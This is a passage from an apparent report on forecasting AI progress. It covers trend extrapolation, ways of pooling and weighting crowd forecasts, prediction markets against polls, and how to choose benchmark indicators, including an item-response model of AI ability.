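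Armstrong also gathered five small studies of combined extrapolations. Compared with the average error of the individual methods, combining them reduced error by between 12% (two methods for international air travel) and 92% (three methods for retail sales in Salt Lake City). The studies covered so few forecasts that the sizes of these gains mean little. Beating the average error of several methods is also easier than beating the best of them, although a forecaster seldom knows in advance which one is best. Armstrong advised averaging the forecasts of three or four inexpensive methods, as different from one another as possible, with equal weights.

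### Rule-based forecasting

Equal weighting uses the same weights for a steady series as for an erratic one. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992) tested whether a forecaster could do better by changing the weights according to what the series looks like and what drives it.

They surveyed 49 forecasters and researchers about which features of a time series should affect the choice of method, and found few strong opinions and much disagreement. They then recorded five experts, including Armstrong, thinking aloud while forecasting six series. They used these recordings, earlier research and trials on 36 series to build a set of 99 rules that used 18 features of a series. The rules combined four forecasts: no change, a straight line fitted to the whole history, and two forms of smoothing with a trend, Holt's method and Brown's method.

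The procedure works roughly as follows:

- The forecaster cleans the data, for example by dropping early years that reflect a different process, and decides whether the series grows by amounts or by percentages.
- The forecaster also names the main force on the series, such as growth, decay or a pull back towards an average, or marks it as unknown.
- The rules build a short-range model, which relies mostly on recent trends, and a long-range model, which gives more weight to the line through the whole history.
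- They reduce the slope when the evidence conflicts, for example when the recent trend and the long-run trend point in opposite directions.
- They blend the two models, giving the long-range one more weight as the horizon increases.

In the short-range model, the latest reading normally gets 20% of the weight in the estimate of the current level. If the recent trend is unstable, this rises to 50%, and the no-change forecast gets an extra 20% of the weight in the estimate of the slope. If nobody knows what force is acting on the series, the long-range slope shrinks by 5% for each year after the first. This rule alone reduces the slope to 77% of its original value by the sixth year.

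General Motors' sales show why knowledge about a series matters. The forecaster's data ended in 1970, when a strike cost the company 20% of its annual sales. A method that used only the numbers would have started its forecast from this unusually low figure. The rules allow the forecaster to correct for the strike by replacing that figure with the average of it and the forecast for 1970 that the rules would have produced a year earlier.

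For the main test, Collopy and Armstrong used 90 other annual series from the first Makridakis competition, in three batches, and withheld the last six years of each series. They recalibrated the rules after each of the first two batches. They mainly compared the rules' forecasts with a simple average of forecasts from smoothing methods in that competition. The test therefore compared two ways of weighting combined extrapolations and did not include an average of the raw past readings.

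The median percentage error of the rule-based forecasts was 13% lower than that of the equal-weight average one year ahead and 42% lower six years ahead. With the three batches pooled, the advantage was statistically significant at both horizons. In the last batch, the rule-based forecast was closer for 61% of the series, but its mean percentage error, which a few very large misses can dominate, was higher than that of the equal-weight average.

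The 42% figure is also partly due to the equal-weight average being a weak benchmark. One year ahead, the average's error was 22% lower than a typical component method's, but six years ahead it was higher. Collopy and Armstrong suggest that errors are more likely to offset one another over short horizons. Of all the annual series they analysed, 87% had a rising long-run trend, while some of the averaged methods forecast a flat line. Over six years, those methods would mostly have missed in the same direction.

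Collopy and Armstrong had predicted which kinds of series would favour their rules. They tested this prediction on all 126 series, including the 36 they had used to develop the rules, so the following figures are somewhat less independent than those from the main test. The errors are cumulative over the six years.

| Kind of series | Rule-based error against no change | Rule-based error against equal weights |
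|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant trend | 46% lower | Lower |
| Low uncertainty | 45% lower | Lower |
| Known force behind the series | 45% lower | 23% lower |
| Two or more signs of instability | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

When a series showed at most one sign of instability, the rules were significantly more accurate than equal weights. When the force behind the series was unknown, the two were about equally accurate. On series without a significant trend, the rules did as well as the no-change forecast because their forecasts moved towards it. Holt's method kept projecting a slope on these series, and its error was 50% higher than the no-change forecast's.

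Many of the 99 rules were based on little data, and the rule for an unusual last reading applied to only two series. Collopy and Armstrong coded the features themselves, often from descriptions as vague as "Company Data". They agreed on 89% of the codings in the last batch, but they had similar experience, and other forecasters might code the same series differently. Half of the series used to fit the rules had at least 15 yearly observations, and they did not know how well the rules would work on shorter series.

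The study therefore supports varying the weight on a trend more strongly than it supports any particular number in its rules. Judging whether a series grew by a constant amount or a constant percentage gave more accurate forecasts than choosing whichever form fitted the past better. That judgment matters a great deal for AI companies' revenue, because the two assumptions soon lead to very different forecasts.

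### Forecasts of technologies

Technology costs resemble AI progress more than grocery sales do, because many of these costs have fallen for decades. Farmer and Lafond tested their random walk with drift, described earlier, by making forecasts from past dates. They estimated the drift from a short run of years before each date and compared the forecasts with later costs. After they allowed for correlated shocks, the errors from 53 technologies at different horizons followed approximately one common distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the errors from many technologies to estimate how far off a forecast for one of them is likely to be.

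This backtest is mainly evidence about the size of the errors. Its main sample also contained only technologies with a significant record of improvement, which favours extrapolation. For solar modules, though, the drift and shock size given earlier allow a rough comparison with the no-change forecast. If that drift is the true one and shocks are independent, the typical errors are:

| Forecast | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
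|---|---|---|
| No change | Factor of 1.20 | Factor of 3.0 |
| Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Factor of 1.18 | Factor of 2.3 |
| Drift estimated from 33 yearly changes | Factor of 1.16 | Factor of 1.7 |

The slope hardly matters over one year but matters a lot over ten, even when the forecaster has only five changes to estimate it from. These results are calculated from the model, and a lasting change in the drift would increase the ten-year errors of both extrapolations.

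Predictions of when a technological event will happen are harder to test because someone has to decide whether it happened. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded past forecasts and compared nine of their attributes. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts were about as likely to put an event too early as too late.

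Forecasts that drew on experts predicted the most events that actually took place. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Some of the difference may come from the choice of questions, since forecasters are more likely to use a quantitative method for a technology with a good record of measurements and a clearly defined target. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the reason was not clear from the data.

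### Election polls

Polls are a useful contrast because they are noisy and the support they measure often changes slowly. A random poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points for a candidate near 50%. Suppose a forecaster uses six weekly polls of this size to predict the candidate's support four weeks after the last one. If support is constant, the average of the six has a typical error of 0.65 points, compared with 2.5 for a line fitted through them. The line is more accurate only if support changes steadily by more than about 0.4 points a week, both during the polling and for the four weeks after it.

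Some apparent trends in polls come from changes in who responds rather than from voters changing their minds. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) studied the 2012 American presidential campaign, when polls swung widely around the first debate. It found that campaign events had changed who answered the surveys more than how people intended to vote, and that the real swings were quite small. A forecaster who extrapolated the swing after the debate would mostly have extrapolated a change in the sample. Similarly, AI indicators can rise for reasons other than better models, for example if an evaluator changes the questions or gives newer models better tools.

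An average of polls can still miss badly if the pollsters share an error. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) analysed 4,221 late polls for 608 state-level elections. The typical poll missed by about 3.5 points, roughly twice what its stated margin of error implied. Polls for the same election shared an error of about 2 points on average.

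### Which of these conditions AI data meet

AI indicators most clearly meet the condition of a strong trend. For example, the best OSWorld score rose far more during 2025 than sampling error could explain. A flat average would have forecast that rise poorly, as it did the yearly series in the first competition. The case for extrapolating is weaker when a benchmark's scores have hardly moved or are close to its ceiling.

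Uncertainty is low for some AI indicators and high for others. Repeated scores on a large, unchanged benchmark can show the direction of progress quite precisely. Three or four results on a new benchmark are too few to do this, and Collopy and Armstrong's findings give little reason to prefer a trend there unless similar benchmarks supply one. As long as developers keep spending more on computing power and research, forecasters can reasonably label the force on most capability indicators "growth". Under the 1992 rules, a known force in the same direction as the trend justifies giving the trend more weight.

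Stability is the condition that AI data meet least well. Revenue at the three companies in the AI Digest survey grew much faster in 2025 than respondents expected, and gains on benchmarks have to slow as scores approach 100%. Evaluators then move to harder tests, so few benchmarks last long enough to provide anything close to 15 yearly readings. On the least stable series in the 1992 test, equal weights did slightly better than the rules.

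For an indicator that is rising fast and still far from its ceiling, this evidence favours projecting most of the current slope over the next year. Over several years, it favours averaging forecasts that use different amounts of the slope, because the current pace may not last. The average should include a flat forecast only if a complete stop is plausible, because a flat forecast always lowers the average when the indicator is rising.

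## Pooling forecasts from people and models

For most questions about AI, there are forecasts from people as well as from fitted lines, and many of these questions are about a probability, such as the chance that a model will reach a certain score by a certain date. Pooling combines several such forecasts into one. If five people give the same event probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80%, the pooled forecast can be anything from 26% to 49%, depending on the pooling rule.

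### The rules

The mean of the five forecasts is 36% and the median is 30%. The mean depends on the value of every forecast, so it is more sensitive than the median to how far the outer ones lie from the middle. If the person who forecast 80% had said 95% instead, the mean would rise by 3 points and the median would stay the same. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Dropping the 10% and 80% forecasts gives a trimmed mean of 30%, the same as the median.

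Another rule averages odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 80% means odds of 4 and 20% means odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For the five forecasts, this gives odds of (0.111 × 0.25 × 0.429 × 0.667 × 4)^(1/5) = 0.50, or a probability of 33%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. The rule gives forecasts near 0% or 100% a lot of influence. If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 10%, the pooled forecast would fall to 16%, while the ordinary mean would fall only to 34%. A single forecast of 0% would make the pooled forecast 0%, so individual forecasts need limits, such as 1% and 99%.

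All these rules give an answer somewhere between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be a mistake when people know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each have a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each of them says 75%. Somebody with both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%, but every average of 75% and 75% is 75%. Extremizing tries to recover the lost information by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

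extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

With *a* = 2, the two forecasts of 75% become 90%. If both people had seen the same evidence, the right power would be 1. The best power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is hard to know without a record of past questions. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, fitted the power to earlier seasons of a forecasting tournament and used 1.5 for teams of ordinary forecasters and 1.32 for teams of top performers. At 1.5, the geometric mean of the five forecasts in the example falls from 33% to 26%.

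This formula moves forecasts away from 50%, which is only sensible if somebody who knew nothing specific about the question would say 50%. INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser* recommends moving away from the base rate instead, because evidence is what takes an informed forecaster away from the base rate in the first place. In logarithms of odds:

pooled = base rate + *a* × (average forecast − base rate)

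If events of this kind happen 20% of the time, the five forecasters have on average found reasons to go above the base rate. Extremizing away from 20% with the same power raises the pooled forecast from 33% to 42%, whereas extremizing away from 50% lowered it to 26%.

A forecaster with more information about the five people can also give them unequal weights:

weighted mean = (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

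The weights can reflect each person's past accuracy or how recent their forecast is. The simplest recency rule drops old forecasts. For the ordinary teams, Atanasov and colleagues used only the most recent 20% of forecasts and gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of the median person.

| Pooling rule | Result for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80% |
|---|---|
| Mean | 36% |
| Median, or mean without the highest and lowest | 30% |
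| Geometric mean of odds | 33% |
| The same, extremized from 50% with *a* = 1.5 | 26% |
| The same, extremized from a base rate of 20% | 42% |
| Mean, with triple weight on the 80% forecaster for past accuracy | 49% |
| Mean of the three newest forecasts, if these are 20, 40 and 80% | 47% |

### Bias, information and noise

The best rule for pooling forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts, illustrated by a game in which people predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. After seeing the first toss, they should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, and this variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say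 36% before any toss, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one would also say 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise.

They applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. For forecasts made 30 days before a question closed, removing all noise would have cut the typical forecaster's Brier score by about half, removing all bias would have cut it by about a quarter, and full information would have removed the rest. These shares depend on a statistical model, which could count some systematic error as noise if it doesn't represent that error.

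*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up study of pooling rules by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For people without training in probability, taking the mean improved the Brier score by 0.07 through lower noise but worsened it by 0.02 through greater bias and lost information. The extra bias arises because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so errors in forecasts near either end mostly push them towards the middle. Averaging on a stretched scale, similar to the logarithm of the odds, removed most of this bias.

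Extremizing can add information and correct bias, but its effect depends on the direction of the crowd's error. Every question in these studies asked about a change from the status quo, and only about 19% of the changes happened. Untrained forecasters overestimated the probability of these changes on average. Extremizing lowered forecasts that were already below 50%, which corrected this bias apart from any gain in information.

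When a crowd's forecast is already too low, the same step makes the error worse. In the five-person example, extremizing away from 50% lowers the forecast from 33% to 26%, which improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen less than about 30% of the time. The AI Digest questions on OpenAI's risk ratings are a small real example, in which all three scored events happened. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 would have slightly improved the scores for the medians of 60% and 65%, but it would have lowered the third median from 30% to 22% and worsened its score from 0.49 to 0.61. The mean score would have risen from 0.26 to 0.27.

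For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving people relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts, because nobody is likely to have much private information about the distant future. Their data cover only the last 60 days before a question closed, so applying this advice to AI milestones years away is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one if everyone is reading the same benchmark results. For superforecasters, who had ranked in the top 2% of an earlier season, plain averaging did about as well as any more complicated rule except shortly before the outcome.

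### Correcting for shared information

Averaging forecasts gives too much weight to evidence that everyone has seen, because that evidence affects every forecast while errors in private evidence tend to cancel. Adding forecasters does not reduce the resulting shared error.

Pivoting estimates the size of the error by asking each person for both a forecast and a guess at the average forecast of the others. People with private evidence expect others to have less of it, or different evidence, so their guesses about the others stay closer to the shared information. The gap between the average forecast and the average guess therefore shows the direction in which private evidence moves the forecasts.

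Suppose a published figure puts a company's revenue at $20 billion, the true outcome will be $60 billion, and a large crowd has private evidence that is correct on average. If each person gives half the weight to each source, the average forecast is $40 billion. Each person also guesses the average forecast of the others, expecting their private evidence to match his or her own forecast. These guesses average $30 billion, halfway between the published figure and the average forecast. The average forecast is $10 billion above the average guess and $20 billion below the true outcome, so the right correction is to add twice the gap between forecast and guess. In general, if private evidence has an average weight of *u*, the correction is 1/*u* times the gap.

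Nobody knows *u* in practice. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, compares two rules that avoid estimating it:

minimal pivot = average forecast + (average forecast − average guess about others)

neutral pivot = average forecast + 2 × (average forecast − average guess about others)

In the revenue example, the two rules give $50 billion and $60 billion. Rilling proves that, for large crowds that fit his model, two is the largest multiple that never gives a higher expected squared error than the plain mean. He applied both rules to data from twelve experiments in which people had estimated calories, grocery prices, the bias of coins, basketball results and answers to trivia questions. The neutral pivot had a lower error than the mean in all twelve experiments and the lowest error of the seven methods in eight. The gains varied widely. In one coin experiment, designed to have both shared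 and private evidence, the error fell from 7.5 to 5.3. For the basketball tournament's round of 64, it fell only from 0.434 to 0.431.

None of these tasks resembles a forecast of AI progress several years ahead. Pivoting also requires someone in the crowd to have good private evidence. If no respondent to the AI Digest survey had known that its revenue figure was outdated, their forecasts would have matched their guesses of one another's forecasts, and pivoting would not have changed the pooled forecast.

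### Weighting people by their record

*Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, by Budescu and Chen, reports that weighting people by their past scores, the obvious way to use a track record, made the pooled forecast worse than an unweighted average, while using a different measure of skill made it better.

Budescu and Chen call this measure a person's contribution. They score the crowd's mean forecast on past events with and without that person and take the difference. If the event in the five-person example happens, the mean of 36% has a Brier score of 0.41. Without the person who said 80%, the mean would have been 25% and the score 0.56, so that person improved the crowd's score by 0.15. The person who said 10% made it worse by 0.08. They average these differences over many events, drop everyone whose contribution is negative, and weight the others in proportion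 to their contributions.

Their main data came from a website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 current events. For the weighting, they used the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. They scored the crowd from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 75.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.7 |
| Weights based on each person's own past score | 77.4 |
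| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |

Weighting people by their contribution to the crowd's accuracy closed about 28% of the gap between the equal-weight score and a perfect one. About 60% of that gain came from simply dropping the people who had made the crowd's forecasts worse, without giving anyone extra weight. Budescu and Chen argue that a person's individual score is a poor guide for weighting because most people do well on the same easy questions and badly on the same hard ones. To have a high contribution, a person must be right when the rest of the crowd is wrong.

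An earlier version of *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* calculated the weights for each event from all the other events, including later ones whose outcomes a real forecaster would not yet know. It therefore added a test on 90 new events, updating the weights only as outcomes became known. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of the 90, and the average score rose from 83.6 to 87.9. On the 16 economic events, however, weights based on economic questions alone lowered the score from 83.7 to 78.6. The published version covers almost 200 events and replicates the main result on economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

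### Polls and markets

A prediction market pools forecasts through trading. In a typical one, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30%. Traders who think the price is too low expect to profit by buying, and their purchases push it up. A prediction poll asks people for probabilities and combines them with a formula.

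In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants in the Good Judgment Project to markets or polls and compared the results on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers weighted forecasts by recency and past accuracy and recalibrated the result, polls of people working in teams beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that teams had up to 15 members, who collaborated on their forecasts. Because the team polls combined discussion with statistical pooling, their advantage over the market does not measure the effect of the pooling formula alone.

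The 2024 study compared markets and team polls again, using 136 questions and a different market design. It also separated small groups of superforecasters from groups of other forecasters that were about three times as large. These Brier scores are on the 0-to-2 scale.

| System | Larger ordinary crowd | Smaller crowd of superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, weighted and extremized | 0.203 | 0.156 |

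The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant, but the difference between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters was large. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' polls had a 15% lower score than the full formula applied to the larger crowd. Atanasov and colleagues could not assign the superforecasters to markets or polls entirely at random, but this matters less when comparing superforecasters with ordinary forecasters. For someone organizing a forecast of AI progress, finding ten people with good records is probably more useful than refining the formula for a hundred people without such records.

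Markets and polls can also complement each other. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that forecasts that combined market prices with people's stated probabilities were significantly more accurate than prices alone, so the prices did not reflect everything the participants knew.

### A trend model as one more forecaster

A forecaster can add a fitted trend to the pool as if it were another person. The trend's forecast is a number for a question about a benchmark score, and the share of its forecast range in which the event happens for a question about an event. If a trend model gave 60% in the five-person example, the mean of the six forecasts would be 40%. Giving the model and the five people's mean equal weight would instead produce 48%.

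The better choice depends on how much the people already rely on the trend. Suppose the five people and the trend each have a typical error of 10 points, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.5. If the trend's errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with each person's, the trend counts as a sixth forecast and should get one sixth of the weight. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, it should get 37.5%, because it adds evidence that another similar person could not.

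For two unbiased forecasts, the weight with the smallest expected squared error depends on their typical errors, σ, and the correlation between the errors, ρ. John Bates and Clive Granger proposed it in 1969. For a trend T and a crowd C:

weight on trend = (σ_C² − ρσ_Tσ_C) / (σ_T² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Tσ_C)

With typical errors of 10 points for the trend and 8 for the crowd, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the ideal weight on the trend is (64 − 40)/(100 + 64 − 80), or 0.29. If the trend forecasts a score of 60 and the crowd 50, the combined forecast is 52.9. Its typical error is 7.6 points, compared with 7.8 for equal weights and 8 for the crowd alone. Including the less accurate forecast still helps, but using the ideal weight instead of one half reduces the typical error by only about a quarter of a point.

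The ideal weight changes a great deal with the correlation, even when the typical errors remain at 10 and 8:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on trend | Error with best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

If the errors of the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the trend adds nothing to the crowd's forecast. A correlation that high could arise if the forecasters all looked at the same chart and extended it by eye. At 0.9, the formula gives the trend a negative weight. When both forecasts usually miss in the same direction and the trend misses by more, the best forecast lies on the other side of the crowd's forecast from the trend's. Few people would want to rely on a negative weight when the correlation was estimated from a handful of questions.

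### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

In practice a forecaster has to estimate the errors and the correlation from past questions, and mistakes in these estimates can easily make the combined forecast worse than one with equal weights. If by chance the forecaster estimated the trend's error at 8 points and the crowd's at 10, when the true values are 10 and 8, the formula would give the trend a weight of 0.71. The combined forecast would then have a true typical error of 8.5 points, which is higher than the error with equal weights or from the crowd alone.

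The cost of a wrong weight has a simple form:

squared error = smallest possible + (weight used − best weight)² × variance of the difference between the two errors

In the example, the smallest possible squared error is 57.1 and the variance of the difference is 84. Equal weights differ from the best weight by 0.21, which adds 3.9 to the squared error. An estimated weight does better only if, on average, it is closer to the best weight than equal weights are. If the errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent from one question to the next, estimating the weight from *n* past questions multiplies the smallest possible squared error by 1 + 1/(*n* − 2).

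When the weight is estimated from ten past questions, the typical error is 8.0 points, compared with 7.8 for equal weights. The estimated weight gives a smaller error with about 17 or more questions. Collecting 17 independent outcomes for questions about annual AI milestones could take many years, and by then the relative accuracy of the trend and the crowd might have changed.

Weights are harder to estimate with more forecasters, because five forecasters have five error sizes and ten correlations to estimate. Under the same assumptions, weights estimated from 20 past questions give a squared error 27% above the smallest possible for five forecasters, compared with 6% for two. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, cites work showing that estimated weights fluctuate most when forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors are highly correlated. Equal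 weights also tend to do well under these conditions.

Huang and colleagues propose keeping the simple average unless past data provide enough evidence against it. Their test looks for the most plausible set of true biases, errors and correlations that would make the simple average at least as good as the weighted one, then calculates how surprising the past data would be if that set were true. In simulations with few past judgments, the test made fewer mistakes than cross-validation, the usual method, which tests weights on data not used to fit them.

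Budescu and Chen's success is consistent with this. They estimated one number per person instead of every correlation, and most of their gain came from leaving people out. Their crowd also included many volunteers whose skill varied widely, so equal weights suited it less well than they would suit one careful trend model and one good crowd. For that pair, equal weights are a sensible default, with less weight on the trend if the forecasters clearly used it already.

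### Can a drift in the crowd's forecast be extrapolated?

Crowd forecasts also form time series, which forecasters may be tempted to extrapolate. If a crowd's probability has risen from 20% to 30% to 40% over three months, they might expect 50% next month and use that figure now.

A rational forecaster should not expect their probability to rise or fall on average. If they expect to say 50% next month on average, the evidence they already have justifies 50% today. The direction of a single change can still be partly predictable. Suppose a test result next month will move the forecast from 30% to either 50% or 20%. For today's 30% to be correct, the rise must have a one-in-three chance and the fall a two-in-three chance, since 50/3 + 2 × 20/3 = 30. The fall is twice as likely as the rise but half as large, so the expected change is zero.

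Questions with a deadline show the same pattern over a longer period. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens within a year is 46%. If six months pass without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining six is 26%. The probability falls steadily as long as nothing happens, but this fall balances the chance that the event happens and the probability jumps to 100%, so extrapolating the fall would be a mistake.

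A real crowd's average forecast can drift for less rational reasons, such as people failing to update old forecasts. On the website that Budescu and Chen studied, 90% of people never revised their first forecast. Suppose news should move everyone from 30% to 50%, but only half the crowd has responded. The mean is 40%, and it will drift towards 50% as the others update. Extrapolating this drift could improve the forecast, but averaging only recent forecasts would address the problem more directly.

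To test for drift, a researcher can compare successive changes across many questions:

next change = *c* + β × last change

If the probabilities are rational, both *c* and β are zero. A positive β means the crowd reacts too slowly and its movements tend to continue, while a negative β means it overreacts and later reverses. The questions have to be reasonably independent, because twenty AI questions whose probabilities all moved after the same model release provide little more evidence than one.

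Ordinary accuracy scores can hide predictable reversals in a forecast. In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) compared three statistical models with a prediction market on the 2024 American elections. They argue that average daily Brier scores reward such reversals if the temporary move is towards the eventual outcome. For example, if an event happens, a model that jumps from 50% to 80% for a day because of a flaw, and then returns to 50%, gets a better average score than one that stays at 50%.

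A well-known example of drift in AI forecasts comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. In 2020, its median forecast for the first general AI system was about 2070. By the end of 2024 it was about 2031, and a year later it was about 2033. These are rounded values from a single question, but they allow a rough test of a forecast made by extrapolating the trend at the end of 2024.

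| Rule applied at the end of 2024 | Median expected a year later |
|---|---|
| Continue the fall in calendar years | About 2022 |
| Continue the percentage fall in the remaining wait | About 2030 |
| No change in the date | 2031 |
| No change in the remaining wait | 2032 |

The first rule gives a date that had already passed. The second gives a possible date but misses by more than either no-change rule. One year is very little evidence, and the percentage rule would have done much better during the earlier fall. A single question can't show whether that long fall came from a crowd that was slow to react or from a series of real surprises, all in the same direction.

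The median date also follows a different rule from a probability. If general AI had a constant chance of arriving each year, the median wait would stay the same, so the median date would move one year later with every year that passed without it. A shift from 2031 to 2032 over a year would then reflect no news, and an unchanged date would mean that forecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress. To test for drift, a forecaster should therefore track the probability of arrival by a fixed year, such as 2035. They should not extrapolate the median date without evidence that the crowd's past changes tended to continue.

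## Choosing and combining indicators of AI progress

The methods described so far work on any series of numbers, but a forecast is only as good as the series it uses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list computing power, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance as possible indicators of AI progress. Some of these are much better suited to extrapolation than others.

### What makes an indicator fit to extrapolate

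An indicator needs a stable scale, so that a gain of a given size means the same thing at the end of the record as at the beginning. Otherwise the fitted slope reflects both progress and changes in the measurement, such as new questions or longer time limits.

The indicator also needs room to rise until the forecast date. A benchmark is most sensitive to progress when models score about 50%. If its scores follow a logistic curve, a common type of S-curve, the same small improvement in a model adds about a third as many points at 90% as at 50%, and a twenty-fifth as many at 99%. Very hard benchmarks are similarly insensitive when scores are near 0%.

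Saturation also limits the number of readings. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which leaves time for 4 to 12 quarterly readings. A longer record makes a slope estimate much more precise, so a benchmark that lasts three years is much more useful to a forecaster than one that lasts 18 months.

Finally, the forecaster has to link the indicator to the milestone. If the milestone is a score of 80% on a benchmark, scores on that benchmark are the obvious indicator. If the milestone is an AI model that can do a programmer's job, the forecaster also has to estimate which score would correspond to that ability. An error in this estimate moves the forecast date even if the trend is exactly right.

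| Indicator | Scale | Room to rise | Readings | Link to capability milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark score | Stable if questions and test conditions stay the same | Ends at 100% or lower | Many models, but only for a few years | Direct if the milestone is a score on it |
| Composite index | Depends on a statistical model | No maximum | Many models over many years | Needs a conversion |
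| Time horizon | Hours of human work, on a particular set of tasks | Limited by the longest tasks | A few dozen models | Fairly close for software tasks |
| Training compute | Number of arithmetic operations | No fixed maximum | Scarce for recent closed models | Indirect |
| Revenue | Dollars | No fixed maximum | Irregular and sometimes out of date | Weak |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has the most stable scale of the five. But its link to capability changes over time, because developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain, since estimates for different families of models range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. If sixfold is roughly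 right, a forecaster who extrapolates compute to the amount a milestone would require today will predict too late a date.

Revenue is the natural indicator for a milestone defined in dollars, but a poor one for a capability milestone because it also depends on prices, sales and the number of customers. A price cut could reduce revenue even in a year when models improved greatly.

### How a plain average can show a false slowdown

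A plain average of benchmark scores can show a slowdown that never happened, even if new benchmarks take over as old ones saturate. Suppose an index averages four benchmarks, two older and easier, and two newer and harder. The best model's ability rises by one unit every year, and it always scores the same on both benchmarks in each pair.

| Year | True ability | Older benchmarks (%) | Newer benchmarks (%) | Plain average (%) | Gain in average |
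|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 9.5 | |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 26 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 82 | 5 | 43.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 95 | 12 | 53.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 99 | 27 | 63 | 9.5 |

As the older benchmarks saturate, the average's yearly gain falls from 17.5 points to 9.5. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the pace of AI progress had almost halved. Someone who saw only the newer benchmarks might conclude that progress was speeding up, since their yearly gains grow from 1 point to 15. In year 6 the newer benchmarks reach 50%, so the average gains 12 points and progress seems to pick up again, although its true pace never changed.

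Dropping saturated benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator removed the two older benchmarks in year 4, the average would fall from 53.5 to 12.

### The Rosetta Stone model and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replace the average with a model that estimates how difficult each benchmark is. The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a single ability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, α:

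expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The parameter α, which Epoch AI calls the benchmark's slope, determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. It is unrelated to the slope of a trend over time.

The invented scores follow this equation, with a difficulty of 1 and an α of 1.5 for the older benchmarks, and 5 and 1 for the newer ones. Rearranging it gives the ability that corresponds to a score:

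ability = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

A score of 12% on a newer benchmark gives 5 + ln(0.12/0.88) = 3.0, and the next year's score of 27% gives 4.0, so the steady progress is visible again.

The same calculation shows that a forecaster can learn little from a saturated benchmark. On an older benchmark, a score of 99% implies an ability of 4.1 and a score of 98% implies 3.6, so a one-point difference, which could easily be due to chance, amounts to half a year of progress. On a newer benchmark, the difference between 27% and 26% amounts to only about a twentieth of a year.

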